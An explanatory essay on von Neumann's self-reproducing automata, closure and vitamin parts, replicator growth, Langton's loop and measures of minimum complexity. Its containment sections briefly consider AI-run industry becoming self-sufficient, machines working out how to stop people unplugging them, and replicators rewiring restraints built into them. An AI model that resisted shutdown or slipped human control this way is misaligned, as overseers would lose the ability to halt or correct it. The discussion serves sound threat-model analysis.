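# Von Neumann's threshold of self-reproduction, grey goo, and the containment of self-expanding industry

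## What is a self-reproducing machine, and what would containing one mean?

A self-reproducing machine is a machine, or a group of machines working together, that builds working copies of itself. Living cells do this, and engineers have made small devices that do it from ready-made pieces. No factory yet copies itself from raw materials without human workers. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, arguing that a machine must pass a certain level of complexity before it can build anything as complex as itself. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned about replicating machines of molecular size. The scenario in which they spread uncontrolled and consume the living world is called grey goo. Since 2025 several researchers have asked what happens to ordinary industry if AI systems run the mines, factories and robots, and the factories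 can build more factories.

### A robot in a storeroom

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe a demonstration that a NASA study group proposed in 1980. A storeroom holds enough subassemblies for two robots and their computers, each kind in a known bin. Robot 1 fetches the pieces of a base, fits the computer and motor controls into it, and builds the arms. It then plugs in the power cord, copies its own software onto a blank diskette, puts the diskette into the new machine's computer and presses the start button. All this would take less than an hour. Robot 2 then builds Robot 3 in the same way, a step the designers called the fertility test. They thought the demonstration would take about five years and $5–50 million in 1980 dollars. About 22 years later, a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University achieved a good part of it with small Lego devices, each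 made from four complex parts.

Robot 1 is a replicator, a system that produces working copies of itself from some supply of parts or materials. Yeast in bread dough is a familiar example. A factory can also be a replicator if it copies itself as a whole, even if no single machine in it can copy itself. In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the published proceedings of the NASA study, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) even count the human economy, because people and their machines together already make all the machines that make machines.

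The diskette holds the robot's description, meaning the stored instructions for building a machine, which a replicator both follows and copies. Similarly, a cook can bake from a recipe card and also photocopy it for a friend, and copying the card requires no knowledge of baking. This double use is central to the design von Neumann presented in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*.

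A self-reproducing machine doesn't have to contain its own description. In what engineers call a broadcast architecture, as Freitas and Merkle explain, the replicating units hold no blueprints and carry out instructions that a transmitter sends to every unit. If the transmitter stops, the units have no instructions to build from. Living cells carry their own blueprints, so cutting off an outside signal would not stop them from reproducing in the same way.

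### Who makes the parts?

Robot 1 couldn't copy itself if the storeroom were empty. It can bolt an arm to a base, but it can't make an arm, a circuit card, or a diskette. The circuit card requires a chip factory, and the motors require copper from a mine. Most of the difficulty of building a robot is in making the parts, which was done before Robot 1 started.

Supplying a machine with complex ready-made parts can make self-reproduction look fast or trivial. Assembly Magazine reported that the engineer Victor Zykov's modular robot could copy itself in 2.5 minutes, which is faster than any bacterium, but the copying stops when the modules run out. The NASA team imagined a robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself. Von Neumann warned in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) that "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it" if the elementary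 parts are too large and capable.

Closure is the degree to which a system produces the parts, materials, energy and information it needs to copy itself. A farm that saves its own seed, breeds its own horses and cuts its own firewood but buys its ploughshares has high but incomplete closure. To test a factory for closure of parts, Freitas and Gilbreath suggest imagining every machine in it broken down into components. If the factory cannot make every component, it cannot fully replicate itself. They apply the same test to materials, energy and information, asking whether the system can work materials in every way required, generate enough energy in the right form, and command and control every step. A plant that smelts its own steel but relies on engineers in another city to steer its robots lacks full closure of information, and those engineers can withhold the control it needs.

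A fully closed factory would still take in sunlight and ore from its surroundings, but it would collect them itself, so nobody would have to deliver anything.

A vitamin part is a component that a replicator cannot make and must receive from outside. The name comes from nutrition, because the human body cannot make vitamin C and has to get it from food. RepRap's *Category:Vitamin* lists microcontroller chips, motors, wiring, bolts and grease among the vitamins of a 3D printer that prints many of its own parts. For the first version of that printer, *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* estimated that the machine could make 67 percent of its own parts after some redesign, and 94 percent after three new tool heads were added. Motors, a heating element and some of the electronics would still have to come from outside until much later.

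A printer with 94 percent closure and no supply of motors can make parts such as brackets, but no complete printers. For anyone who wants to stop it from reproducing, the size of the gap matters less than who controls the missing parts, how hard substitutes are to find, and how many spares are already in stock. If there are enough chips in stock for ten years, withholding new ones would have no effect until those ran out.

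Engineers sometimes create the gap on purpose. Freitas and Merkle cite a therapeutic gut bacterium from which genetic engineers removed the gene for making thymidine, a substance the cell needs. The bacterium survives in the gut, which supplies thymidine, but dies within 72 hours of leaving it.

### Growth and containment

Doubling time is the time a population of machines, or an industry's output, takes to double. Savings at 7 percent interest double in about ten years. A population that starts at N₀ and doubles every T years will number N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years, as long as nothing it needs runs short. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, and twenty doublings by about a million.

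Robot production already has a doubling time, although people still build the robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts production of humanoid robots at about 16,000 in 2025, with output doubling every six months on the trend since 2022. The average doubling time across all kinds of robot is nearer three years. The humanoid trend starts from a few thousand units, so it is a weak guide to growth at a few million, and it describes human-run factories adding capacity. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* applies the same measure to an industry that has automated its physical work, where the robots themselves would expand production.

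Doubling time matters because stopping growth takes time. Suppose people need three months to notice a problem and act on it. In that time, factories that double once a year will grow by 19 percent, while machines that double once a week will multiply about 8,000-fold. The starting size matters too. Eight thousand small machines descended from a single one might fit in a warehouse, while 19 percent more of an industry that already covers a continent is an enormous amount of new plant.

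Containing a replicating system means keeping it within limits set by people and being able to halt its growth and shut it down. Mint planted in a pot is contained because the pot holds the roots in and the gardener can pull the plant up. In an open bed, the roots can spread, and any scrap left in the soil can grow into a new plant.

The NASA team proposed ways both to limit a replicator's growth and to shut it down. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a counter in the replicator's instructions that ends the copying after a fixed number of generations, and a radio signal from Earth that cuts the main power line. They expected cutting the power to be fairly easy for large factories, which generate power in one place and distribute it, whereas an animal generates energy in every cell. They were more worried about machines of roughly 100 to 10,000 kilograms, because a large population of those might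 become almost physically impossible to control unless the designers had limited its growth in advance.

They also discussed what they called the unpluggability problem, which has two forms. A machine might work out how to stop people from unplugging it. Or people might be physically able to unplug a machine but depend on it too much to do so, which could happen even if the machine had no intelligence. The team asked whether the United States could, even at that time, unplug all its computers, or the Social Security Administration.

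### Four thresholds

Writers on self-reproducing machines often speak of a threshold. The word can refer to at least four things, and an argument that switches between these meanings will be flawed.

The copying threshold is the complexity a machine needs in order to build another machine as complex as itself. A lathe that turns screws falls below it. The complexity required depends heavily on the parts available to the machine, as the fuse-inserting robot shows.

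The improvement threshold is the complexity needed for copies to become better than their parents and to pass the improvement on. A growing crystal repeats its pattern without improving. To exclude crystals, von Neumann suggested that real self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo inheritable mutations. His own complexity threshold combines copying and improvement, since machines above a critical size can build machines as complex as themselves or more complex, while those below it can build only simpler ones. In the manuscript he began in 1952, however, he listed self-reproduction and evolution as separate questions. He promised a full answer only on self-reproduction, because nobody had yet defined "efficiency" clearly enough for an evolving machine.

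The supply threshold is the closure a system needs to do without any outside supply. Von Neumann deliberately left this question almost entirely out of his theory by placing his machine in a reservoir where every part it needs floats by in large numbers. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the field, points out that the design also leaves out fuel, energy and any means of self-maintenance. A machine could therefore easily pass the copying and improvement thresholds and still stop when its supply of parts is cut off. In *Self-sufficient AI*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers the supply threshold on the scale of a whole civilisation. She describes self-sufficient AI as AI systems and infrastructure that could survive and keep multiplying if all humans died, and thinks it plausible within five to ten years.

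The halting threshold is the point at which people can no longer halt growth. Unlike the other thresholds, no one could locate it by inspecting the machine alone, because it also depends on what people control, how fast they act and what they would lose by acting.

A replicator can pass the other thresholds without passing the halting threshold, or be hard to halt without passing the others. The thymidine-dependent bacterium copies itself and its descendants can evolve, so it is past both of the thresholds that concern complexity, but it dies in three days without thymidine. An ordinary computer worm does not improve itself and cannot make a transistor or generate any of its power, but it can be very hard to eradicate because it runs on machines that their owners need and will not switch off.

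There is a serious argument that the improvement threshold does matter to containment. A machine that can improve might learn to make its own vitamin parts, which would end its dependence on suppliers, or it might alter its own off switch. Freitas and Gilbreath reasoned that a replicator that repairs itself has to be good at analysing and handling its own components, and so could probably rewire any restraints its designers had built in. If so, crossing the threshold could weaken human control over the machine's supplies and restraints, though complexity would not in itself make its growth unstoppable.

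The question is whether we can learn anything from the copying and improvement thresholds about the halting threshold for an industry that AI systems manage, or whether supply dependence, growth rate and scale almost entirely determine when such an industry can be halted.

### Chronology

- **1948.** Von Neumann gives three lectures on automata to a small group at the Institute for Advanced Study in June, and lectures at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September.
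- **1949.** He gives five lectures at the University of Illinois in December.
- **1966.** Nine years after von Neumann's death, the University of Illinois Press publishes *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited and completed from the Illinois lectures and an unfinished manuscript.
- **1980.** A NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara works on a self-replicating lunar factory. NASA publishes the proceedings in 1982.
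- **1986.** Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*.
- **2001–2003.** Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argue in print about molecular assemblers, Drexler's proposed devices for building structures by positioning reactive molecules one after another.
- **2025–2026.** Work on automated industry appears, including Forethought's essay, Cotra's post of 5 January 2026, her debate about its timing in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, and AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

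## What did von Neumann show about a threshold of complexity?

In the last of his five Illinois lectures in December 1949, von Neumann said that anyone who looked at machine tools would conclude that a machine is more complicated than what it makes, as a lathe is more complicated than the screws it turns. A machine that builds another one needs a complete description of it, plus equipment for carrying the description out, so the builder ought to be the more complicated of the two. In a chain of machines building machines, each would be simpler than the one before. Von Neumann called complication "degenerative" in this sense.

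But he found it just as obvious that organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that organisms have become more elaborate over many generations. He noted that a human gene might need to supply only a few cues, because it acts inside another human being who already has the rest of the machinery. But that doesn't explain evolution, which started from simple organisms in lifeless surroundings. He found it inconceivable that those organisms contained any description of their distant descendants.

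A year earlier, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann had called the same puzzle "an apparent conflict of plausibility and evidence". He thought studying organisms wouldn't settle it because nobody understood them well enough. He turned instead to machines on paper, which people understand completely because they specified them. If one such machine could build another as complicated as itself, the rule suggested by lathes would not hold for every machine.

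### Why the machine works from a description

Von Neumann imagined a machine shop with a tool that searches over any object, lists its parts and connections, and then builds a duplicate. Someone could hand the tool a copy of itself, which he thought came quite close to self-reproduction. But the parts of a machine connect in every direction, and it is hard even to keep track of which ones the tool has already listed. A description is easier to copy because it can be a single line of symbols, copied from one end to the other.

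By 1952 he had a deeper reason for using a written description. To find out what a part does, the inspecting tool has to stimulate it and observe the response. In a working machine the stimulus may set off other parts and so change the machine during the inspection, whereas a written description doesn't change when it is read. He also thought it very likely that a machine trying to work out its own description by inspection would run into a logical contradiction, though he didn't prove this.

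Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) are more hopeful about inspection in their review of the field, *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*. They count it as a second workable mechanism, in which a machine scans itself and prints the copy as it goes, without a separate description. Strands of RNA may have reproduced in roughly this way before there were cells. If Sayama and Nehaniv are right, self-reproduction doesn't require a stored description.

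### The construction

Von Neumann's design has three machines, A, B and C, and a description. Write φ(X) for the description of any machine X.

A is a universal constructor. It takes the description φ(X) and builds X from the parts around it, using up the description. The idea came from the mathematician Alan Turing, who had shown that a single computing machine can imitate any other if it receives the other's description. Turing's machine only marks a tape, whereas A assembles objects. On its own, A doesn't break the rule about lathes, because it can build X only if it is given φ(X), which is as complicated as X.

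B is a copier that takes φ(X) and produces two copies of it, without carrying out any of the instructions. It doesn't break the rule either, since two copies of a description are no more sophisticated than one.

C is a controller. It switches the other two on in turn, attaches a description to the finished product and cuts the product loose.

The decisive step is to let X be A + B + C. The machine then starts with a description of its own three components:

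| Step | What happens | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The machine holds one description | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| 1 | B turns the description into two copies | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| 2 | A builds a new machine and uses up one copy | (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| 3 | C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it | (A + B + C), and separately (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |

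None of the three components can reproduce alone, and C can't build or copy anything, but together they produce a machine identical to the original.

In the last row, the parent has given away its only description and can't reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that if B made three copies, the parent could keep one. In the 1948 version, the parent keeps its description. If B makes two copies, ten rounds of reproduction leave eleven machines, only one of which can still reproduce. If B makes three, ten rounds leave 1,024 machines that can all reproduce, as long as the parts last. The two designs are almost equally complicated, so we can't infer much from complexity alone about how fast a population of replicators grows.

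### Why there is no infinite regress

A machine that carries a complete description of itself seems impossible. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, then a description of that description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann met a concrete case of the difficulty when he worked on a grid of cells. Describing a machine that fills a rectangle of 10 by 10 cells requires a number for the state of each of the 100 cells, six more for the machine's position and size, and punctuation between the numbers. The description takes up at least 212 cells, so it can't fit inside the rectangle.

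His solution was to use the description twice. φ(A + B + C) describes the three machines and leaves itself out. A follows it to build the machines, and B copies it to supply what it left out. An English sentence can do the same thing:

*Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who obeys this ends up writing the same sentence. The words in quotation marks describe only the part outside them, and copying those words produces the part inside.

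Von Neumann regarded copying as the essential step. B has a fixed size but can copy a description of any length, including that of a machine much larger than B. The rule that a builder must exceed its product fails at this step.

He also answered a possible objection that the argument is circular, because C must handle any machine X and the X he chose includes C. He had specified A, B and C to work for every X before choosing a particular one, so the definition of C did not depend on that choice.

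### Adding a machine D

The description can also cover another machine, D, which can be anything A can build. The parent, A + B + C with φ(A + B + C + D), then produces A + B + C + D with the same description attached, so the child has a component its parent lacked. In later generations, each machine makes another D along with a copy of itself, much as an organism makes other substances besides offspring.

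A machine has therefore built a more complicated machine, contrary to the lathe rule. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the parent already carried the plans for D. Von Neumann acknowledged in 1948 that a larger and more complex product requires larger instructions. If we count a machine and its description together, the child is more complicated only in that it has carried out plans its parent merely stored. Complexity can rise over many generations without a designer only if the description itself changes.

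### Which changes a child inherits

Suppose D is a drill that makes 5-millimetre holes, and an accident bends the drill in one machine. That machine drills badly, but its child gets a straight drill, because A builds from the description and never inspects the parent's drill. Now suppose the accident instead changes the description to specify a 6-millimetre drill. A builds the 6-millimetre drill, B copies the altered line as accurately as every other line, and all later generations drill 6-millimetre holes.

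Accidents to A, B or C usually stop reproduction. Von Neumann explained that if one element of C changes, C may fail to start A and B at the right time or fail to make the right connections, and the machine can't completely reproduce itself. If the accident happens to the description of A, B or C, the parent still works and builds a child, but the child has a faulty constructor, copier or controller and is sterile.

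So the changes that survive are mostly changes to D. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who concluded that evolution can extend the genetic instructions without redesigning the basic machinery. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, adds that the code A uses should stay almost unchanged as a line of machines evolves this way, as the genetic code has in life on Earth.

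Cells work in much the same way. Ribosomes follow genetic instructions to build proteins, while polymerases copy the DNA without carrying out those instructions. Von Neumann described this division of labour in 1948, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. He was careful about the comparison, though, because he thought a natural gene probably contains general pointers rather than a complete description of the organism.

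Changes to a description don't have to be random. In his 1952 manuscript, von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding devices that rewrite parts of the description in response to the machine's experience, so that its offspring inherit the changes. He considered this a step in the right direction, but said it needed a great deal more analysis, which he didn't provide. A machine that can deliberately revise its own plans wouldn't have to depend on random changes to improve.

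### The kinematic model

A, B and C are so far only boxes in a diagram. To show that they could exist, von Neumann had to specify what they were made of. He considered five models and got furthest with two.

He presented the kinematic model in his June 1948 lectures. The machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of drifting parts, catches the ones it needs and joins them together. Burks later reconstructed eight kinds of part from the listeners' notes and memories. Four of them handle signals:

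- one passes a signal on if it receives one from either of two inputs;
- one requires both inputs;
- one allows one signal to block another;
- one produces signals.

The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a fuser that welds two parts together and a cutter that separates them.

To join two girders, the machine stretches one muscle between them and another from the joint to the tip of the fuser. When a signal arrives, both muscles contract to zero length, which brings the girders and the fuser together at one point. The fuser welds the girders, and the muscles return to their normal length. To identify a passing part, the machine touches it with two feelers and sends a signal into it. A signal-carrying part transmits the signal, a girder doesn't, and a muscle contracts. The description is also made of ordinary parts, as a zigzag chain of girders in which an extra girder sticking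 out at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0.

This model makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that about a dozen simple kinds of part are enough for a machine that builds machines. Von Neumann never wrote out exact rules for how the parts move, meet and connect, and he put off the question of energy, perhaps to solve it later by adding a battery to the list of parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, doubted that including motion was worth the trouble, because it was too unlike real mechanics for anyone to learn about mechanics from it, and it complicated the logic, which von Neumann wanted to study.

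### The 29-state cellular automaton

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a setting in which nothing has to move, called a cellular automaton. It is a grid of cells, like an endless chessboard. At each time step, every cell takes on a new state that depends on its present state and those of its neighbours. In von Neumann's version, each cell has four neighbours and 29 possible states, and every cell follows the same rule. A machine is a pattern of states covering a region of the grid.

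One of the 29 states is blank. Eight belong to ordinary signal lines, which can point in four directions and either carry a pulse or not. Another eight belong to a second kind of line, which can erase cells of the first kind. Four belong to junctions, where signals combine or branch. The remaining eight are states that a blank cell goes through while turning into a working component.

The description is a long row of cells. In Burks's account, the machine reads the row and extends an arm of cells across the grid to an empty area. It fills in two rows of the new machine at a time as the arm draws back, then sends a starting pulse into the finished machine and withdraws the arm. If the description is of the machine itself, the machine also copies the description and attaches the copy to the new machine. Moving an object on the grid means building a copy of it somewhere else and erasing the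 original, so motion is a special case of self-reproduction.

Von Neumann stopped work on the manuscript in about 1953, before he had finished the part of the machine that reads and writes the description. Burks completed the design and corrected the errors, some of which required considerable redesign. *From Idea to Reality* puts the machine and its description at roughly 200,000 cells. The first computer run, in 1995, used a simplified form of the machine.

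The cellular model's result is much firmer than anything in the kinematic model. Its rules are exact, and they allow a universal constructor that can build a copy of itself.

The constructor is universal only in the sense that it can build any machine that is completely inactive until it receives its starting pulse. A half-built machine that was already sending signals could disrupt its own construction. Burks also describes small patterns of cells that no machine could build, because the rules allow them to exist only if they are there at the start.

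The proof also doesn't establish a minimum size for self-reproducing machines. Von Neumann wrote in the manuscript that he was establishing "certain existence theorems" and couldn't show that his constructions were the best possible or his assumptions the fewest possible. The fact that a machine of 200,000 cells can reproduce itself on this grid is no evidence that a machine of 2,000 cells can't. To show there is a threshold, someone would also have to prove that every machine below a certain size builds only simpler machines, and neither model includes such a proof.

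### The critical size

In his 1949 lecture, von Neumann concluded that "complication is degenerative below a certain minimum level". A machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build machines simpler than itself, while a machine above that minimum can build others that are equally complex or more so. He called this a "completely decisive property of complexity".

He was much less sure what complexity is. He called complication a "vague, unscientific, and imperfect" concept and said that nobody yet knew how to measure it. Roughly, he meant the ability to do difficult and involved things, so a machine's complication depended on what it could do, not how intricate it looked. To describe the critical size, he resorted to counting parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. The two measures can give different results, since a tangle of a million girders has many parts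 but does nothing.

Von Neumann thought that with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the minimum number of parts would be large, "in the millions". He added that he had no good estimate, but he expected somebody to produce one before long, with a lot of work. Later researchers have tried. His figure is a guess about a quantity he had not defined.

The lecture's wording also deserves some caution, because the tape recording no longer exists and the typescript made from it had gaps and unintelligible passages. Burks reconstructed the text with the help of audience members' notes. Von Neumann stated the same idea more tentatively in his 1948 paper, which he published in his lifetime. He wrote that complication at its lower levels is "probably degenerative", and he gave no number of parts.

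Von Neumann justified using such a loose concept by pointing out that physicists had to study simple mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy. He hoped that a few worked examples of machines that build machines would eventually lead to the right concept of complication. He meant the A, B, C construction to be one of those examples, not a measurement of complication.

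Von Neumann said in the lecture that above the critical size, the building of machines by machines "can become explosive" if someone arranges it properly. He explained that he meant a sequence in which each machine produces others more complex and more capable than itself. He made no claim in this passage about how quickly the machines multiply or whether anyone could stop them, though "explosive" is easy to read that way today. He dealt with the speed of growth separately, in a model of an expanding economy.

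### The half of the problem he set aside

Before discussing a critical size, von Neumann warned his audience that his method took the elementary parts as given and so had "thrown half of the problem out the window". He thought this might be the more important half.

Von Neumann gave up on explaining how real matter could make up such parts, and why the working parts of organisms are such large molecules or aggregates of molecules, though he called these the most intriguing and important questions. That left the question of how parts with certain properties can be organised into a machine that functions and reproduces.

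The critical number of parts depends on the list of parts chosen, as in the example of the fuse-inserting robot. Von Neumann said there was no rigorous way to choose the list and that two people working independently would rarely agree on one. He compared it to notation in logic, where there were about as many systems as authors. So the critical size can't be a fixed property of machines, and he never completed the list that his "millions" referred to.

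The half of the problem that von Neumann set aside includes nearly all of an industry's mining, refining and chip-making. A factory with the full A, B, C organisation would be above the threshold in his terms even if it bought every motor, because his theory assumes that motors are already available.

### A threshold for copying or for evolution?

Von Neumann's threshold is most commonly read as the level of complexity a machine needs before it can reproduce. Burks encouraged this reading. In his account of the two models, von Neumann asked and essentially answered what kind of logical organisation lets an automaton reproduce itself.

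But very simple things can reproduce. Burks gives the example of a grid in which each cell is either zero or one, and a cell turns to one if any neighbour is one. A single cell in state one then copies itself into the cells around it, and those copies do the same. To exclude such cases, Burks wanted to require "some minimal complexity", so he stipulated that a self-reproducing machine must also be a general-purpose computer. This excludes trivial examples, but it also makes complexity part of the definition, so the finding that self-reproduction takes a complex machine simply follows from that definition.

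The requirement doesn't even exclude trivial cases. Barry McMullin's *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* recounts that in 1973 G. T. Herman designed a grid, with cells simpler than von Neumann's, in which a structure containing a general-purpose computer is copied as automatically as a crystal grows. In 1984 Christopher Langton, the founder of the field of artificial life, proposed a different test: the machine must both follow and copy a description. Langton's own small loop of cells passes this test, but McMullin still thinks it looks trivial.

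McMullin's explanation is that these authors were trying to repair an answer to the wrong question. He thinks von Neumann's real problem was how machines can build machines more complex than themselves, in a general way and with no upper limit, and that self-reproduction was a means to that end. On this reading, the complexity threshold is mainly the improvement threshold described in the first section.

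He also says that a solution would need a large family of machines, from simple to very complex, in which changes to the descriptions lead from one machine to another across the whole family. Every machine in the family should also be able to reproduce, since natural selection can't work otherwise. The A, B, C, D construction provides such a family. A + B + C stays the same, and D can be anything. Each choice of D gives a machine that reproduces, and changes in the description of D lead from one choice to the next.

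The 1949 lecture mostly supports McMullin's reading. Half of von Neumann's puzzle is about organisms becoming more elaborate over time, which he called "one degree better than self-reproduction". His exclusion of crystals also fits this reading, as does his statement of the critical size, which is about whether a machine builds machines simpler or more complex than itself. Rocha reads the lectures similarly, as a search for the minimum complexity that evolution by natural selection requires.

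Some evidence also supports the common reading. The 1948 paper says that at the minimum level automata "which can reproduce themselves, or even construct higher entities" become possible, which puts reproduction before improvement. The 1952 manuscript also treats self-reproduction more fully than evolution. Von Neumann probably didn't separate the two thresholds very carefully, because his design crosses both at once. The description that allows the machine to reproduce is also where inheritable changes occur.

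Other designs can reach one threshold without reaching the other. Sayama and Nehaniv point out that Langton's loop makes exact copies of itself but can't pass on a viable change, so it is above the copying threshold and below the improvement threshold. This is a good reason to prefer McMullin's reading, whatever von Neumann had in mind. The threshold for copying alone can be very low, and almost zero when the surroundings do most of the copying, so a threshold for machines whose descendants can keep improving would be more interesting. McMullin doesn't claim to know where that threshold is, and he leaves open whether von Neumann's design is the simplest that would reach it.

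Von Neumann also did not show that his machines would improve. Sayama and Nehaniv consider the question of rising complexity answered only in principle. The cellular machine has no source of variation, because its rules are exact and it copies its description perfectly. Most errors introduced by hand would break it. Rocha agrees that the computer versions are brittle, but attributes this to the programming rather than the theory, since living cells use the same scheme and are robust.

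Other people did build artificial systems in which replicators vary and compete. *From Idea to Reality* describes the experiments that Nils Aall Barricelli, a physics lecturer from Oslo, began in 1953 on the computer at von Neumann's institute. Barricelli started from numbers that could already copy themselves, so he skipped the step that von Neumann wanted to explain. In his first trials, on graph paper, the numbers copied and mutated but never became anything more complex than numbers. Groups that reproduced and evolved together appeared only after he changed the rules so that each number needed help from another. Sayama and Nehaniv say that von Neumann's own answer was realised in the 1990s, with T. S. Ray's program Tierra and then, in 1999, Sayama's evoloops, which are patterns on a grid. They say that complexity can't evolve without inheritable mutation, but that a population can have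 such mutation without becoming more complex, or without evolving at all.

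## Can the minimum complexity of a replicator be measured?

In Burks's grid, a cell switches on permanently if any of its four neighbours is on, so a single "on" cell becomes five after one step, 13 after two and 221 after ten. If a replicator is anything that leads to more things like itself, the smallest possible replicator is a single cell. Checking von Neumann's guess of millions of parts requires a definition of a replicator that excludes cases like this one.

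Burks asked for a general-purpose computer, but other researchers required a replicator to be a universal constructor. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, thought that requirement was far too strict. Nobody has shown that any living thing is a universal constructor, so the test would exclude every natural example, including the molecules from which life presumably began. Freitas and Merkle also report McMullin's concern that the range of machines a "universal" constructor must be able to build depends heavily on the setting, so it takes some work to ensure that this range includes the constructor itself.

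Requiring the pattern to be complicated doesn't help either. In some grids, a cell switches on exactly when an odd number of its neighbours are on. Doubrovinski (2026) proves in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* that under a rule of this kind every finite pattern multiplies into as many separate copies as one likes. A pattern that encodes an encyclopaedia multiplies as readily as a single cell, and contributes just as little to the copying. Langton had used a similar rule to make the same objection, that the "physics" of the grid was doing the copying.

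Langton's test requires a replicator to both follow and copy its description. The rules of the grid may help it reproduce, as chemistry helps molecules, as long as the pattern itself is mostly responsible.

### A loop of 86 cells

Langton started from a design by E. F. Codd, who had cut the number of states per cell from 29 to eight. In Codd's grid, signals travel along a path of cells with a protective sheath on either side, and each signal is duplicated where the path forks. Langton bent a path into a square loop with an arm, and set a short program of signals circling inside. Where the arm meets the loop, one copy of each signal continues round the loop and the other goes down the arm. The signals that reach the end of the arm make it grow or turn. The fork therefore copies the description, and the tip of the arm carries it out. After four circuits the arm has drawn a second square and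 closed on itself, and the new loop breaks away with its own set of signals. The process takes 151 time steps.

The program has to fit inside a loop of the size it builds. Since a square has four equal sides, Langton needed instructions for only one side and one corner, which the loop runs four times. Even this was too long in Codd's code, which used two signals to extend an arm by one cell and four to turn a left-hand corner, with the signals four cells apart. Six extensions and a corner, as Langton's loop requires, would need 16 signals and 64 cells of path, but the loop has only 28. A bigger loop would have increased the shortfall, because each extra cell of side adds four cells of room and eight cells of program.

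So Langton changed the rules of the grid. One signal now extends the arm, two signals turn the corner, and signals can travel three cells apart. The program drops to eight signals across 24 cells, which is short enough to fit. He made the signals "individually more powerful, at the expense of making them collectively less general", so they could no longer build whatever a designer wanted.

Langton moved complexity from the loop's program into the rules. At three bits per cell, the loop takes 258 bits to write down. His rule table has 219 entries, each with five states to look up and one to produce, so it takes 3,942 bits, about 15 times as many as the loop. An engineer measuring a real machine's complexity can ignore the laws of physics because they are the same for every machine, but Langton's rules have to be counted because he chose them to suit this loop.

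The size of the smallest known replicator on a grid depends on whether it must also be a universal constructor. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives estimates of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for von Neumann's machine, which is a universal constructor. Among later replicators that are not, it lists Langton's loop at 86 cells, one by Byl at 12 and one by Reggia and colleagues at five. The last two use six states per cell. The smallest known universal constructor, by Goucher and Buckley, has 12,877 cells including its tape, according to *Zero-Cell/Zero-Residue* (2025).

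### Computing without reproducing

Burks's repair uses computing power as a sign of real self-reproduction. Any grid that can host a general-purpose computer might seem able to host a replicator too, since a computer can run a program that prints its own text.

Cotler and colleagues proved this guess wrong in October 2025. They designed a single row of cells that works as a tape, with heads that read and write as they move along it. A head leaves an arrow on each cell to show which way it went. If it comes close to another head, or reaches a cell that another head has marked, it stops permanently. A single head can carry out any computation, but heads can't exchange information or produce new heads, so nothing on the tape can reproduce.

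The bar for self-replication here is deliberately low. A pattern of limited size has to go through at least two time steps of activity and produce any number of copies that go through the same activity. The grid fails to meet even this bar, so the result should hold under most other definitions.

They also proved that a grid can support self-replication if it can simulate every other grid with the same number of dimensions, because it can simulate a grid that does. The ability to host a universal self-replicator therefore lies strictly between the ability to host a computer and the ability to simulate all other grids.

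Computing power is a poor measure of the complexity that von Neumann was after, because Langton's loops reproduce without being able to do general computation, and the grid of isolated heads can do any computation but doesn't support reproduction. The program that prints its own text copies a description but doesn't make another computer. Self-copying programs such as those in Tierra produce working copies only because the host system constructs them.

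### Generation rank

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy, engineers at the University of Michigan, looked for a threshold that would apply to robots as well as grids. *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* (2011) assigns each machine a generation rank, which is roughly the number of generations of machines that can descend from it. A screw makes nothing and ranks at the bottom, a lathe that makes screws ranks one higher, and a plant that makes lathes ranks above both. The engineers prove that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring. They also prove that a line of machines can avoid this decline if and only if its first machine reaches a certain threshold rank.

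*Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (Gitik, 2018) illustrates the idea with "machines" that are polynomials, each of which produces its derivative. Starting from t³, the descendants are 3t², 6t, 6 and 0, each simpler than the last. If the class of machines also includes exponential functions, then eᵗ produces eᵗ for ever. The theory requires only a list of machines, a list of resources and a rule for what each machine makes from them, so the number zero also counts as a replicator, because its derivative is zero.

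Kabamba and colleagues use the rank threshold to derive the least information needed to specify a machine whose descendants won't degenerate, and the shortest length of its description in a given language. They tested this on a simulated two-jointed robot arm that moves in a plane and assembles another arm from components. A copy succeeded if every component was within a set tolerance. Because of the arm's geometry, small errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. As an invented example, an error of 0.1 millimetres that grew by a fifth each time would exceed a tolerance of 0.5 millimetres by the ninth generation. When the researchers added sensing and feedback control, errors stopped accumulating and the arms kept reproducing. The calculated thresholds predicted both outcomes.

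In this example, the threshold depends mostly on precision. The arm without feedback has everything it needs to build one copy, but its line still dies out, so a successful first generation doesn't show that a replicator can keep reproducing. The threshold is specific to this arm and these parts, because the arm starts with finished components and a looser tolerance would make its task easier.

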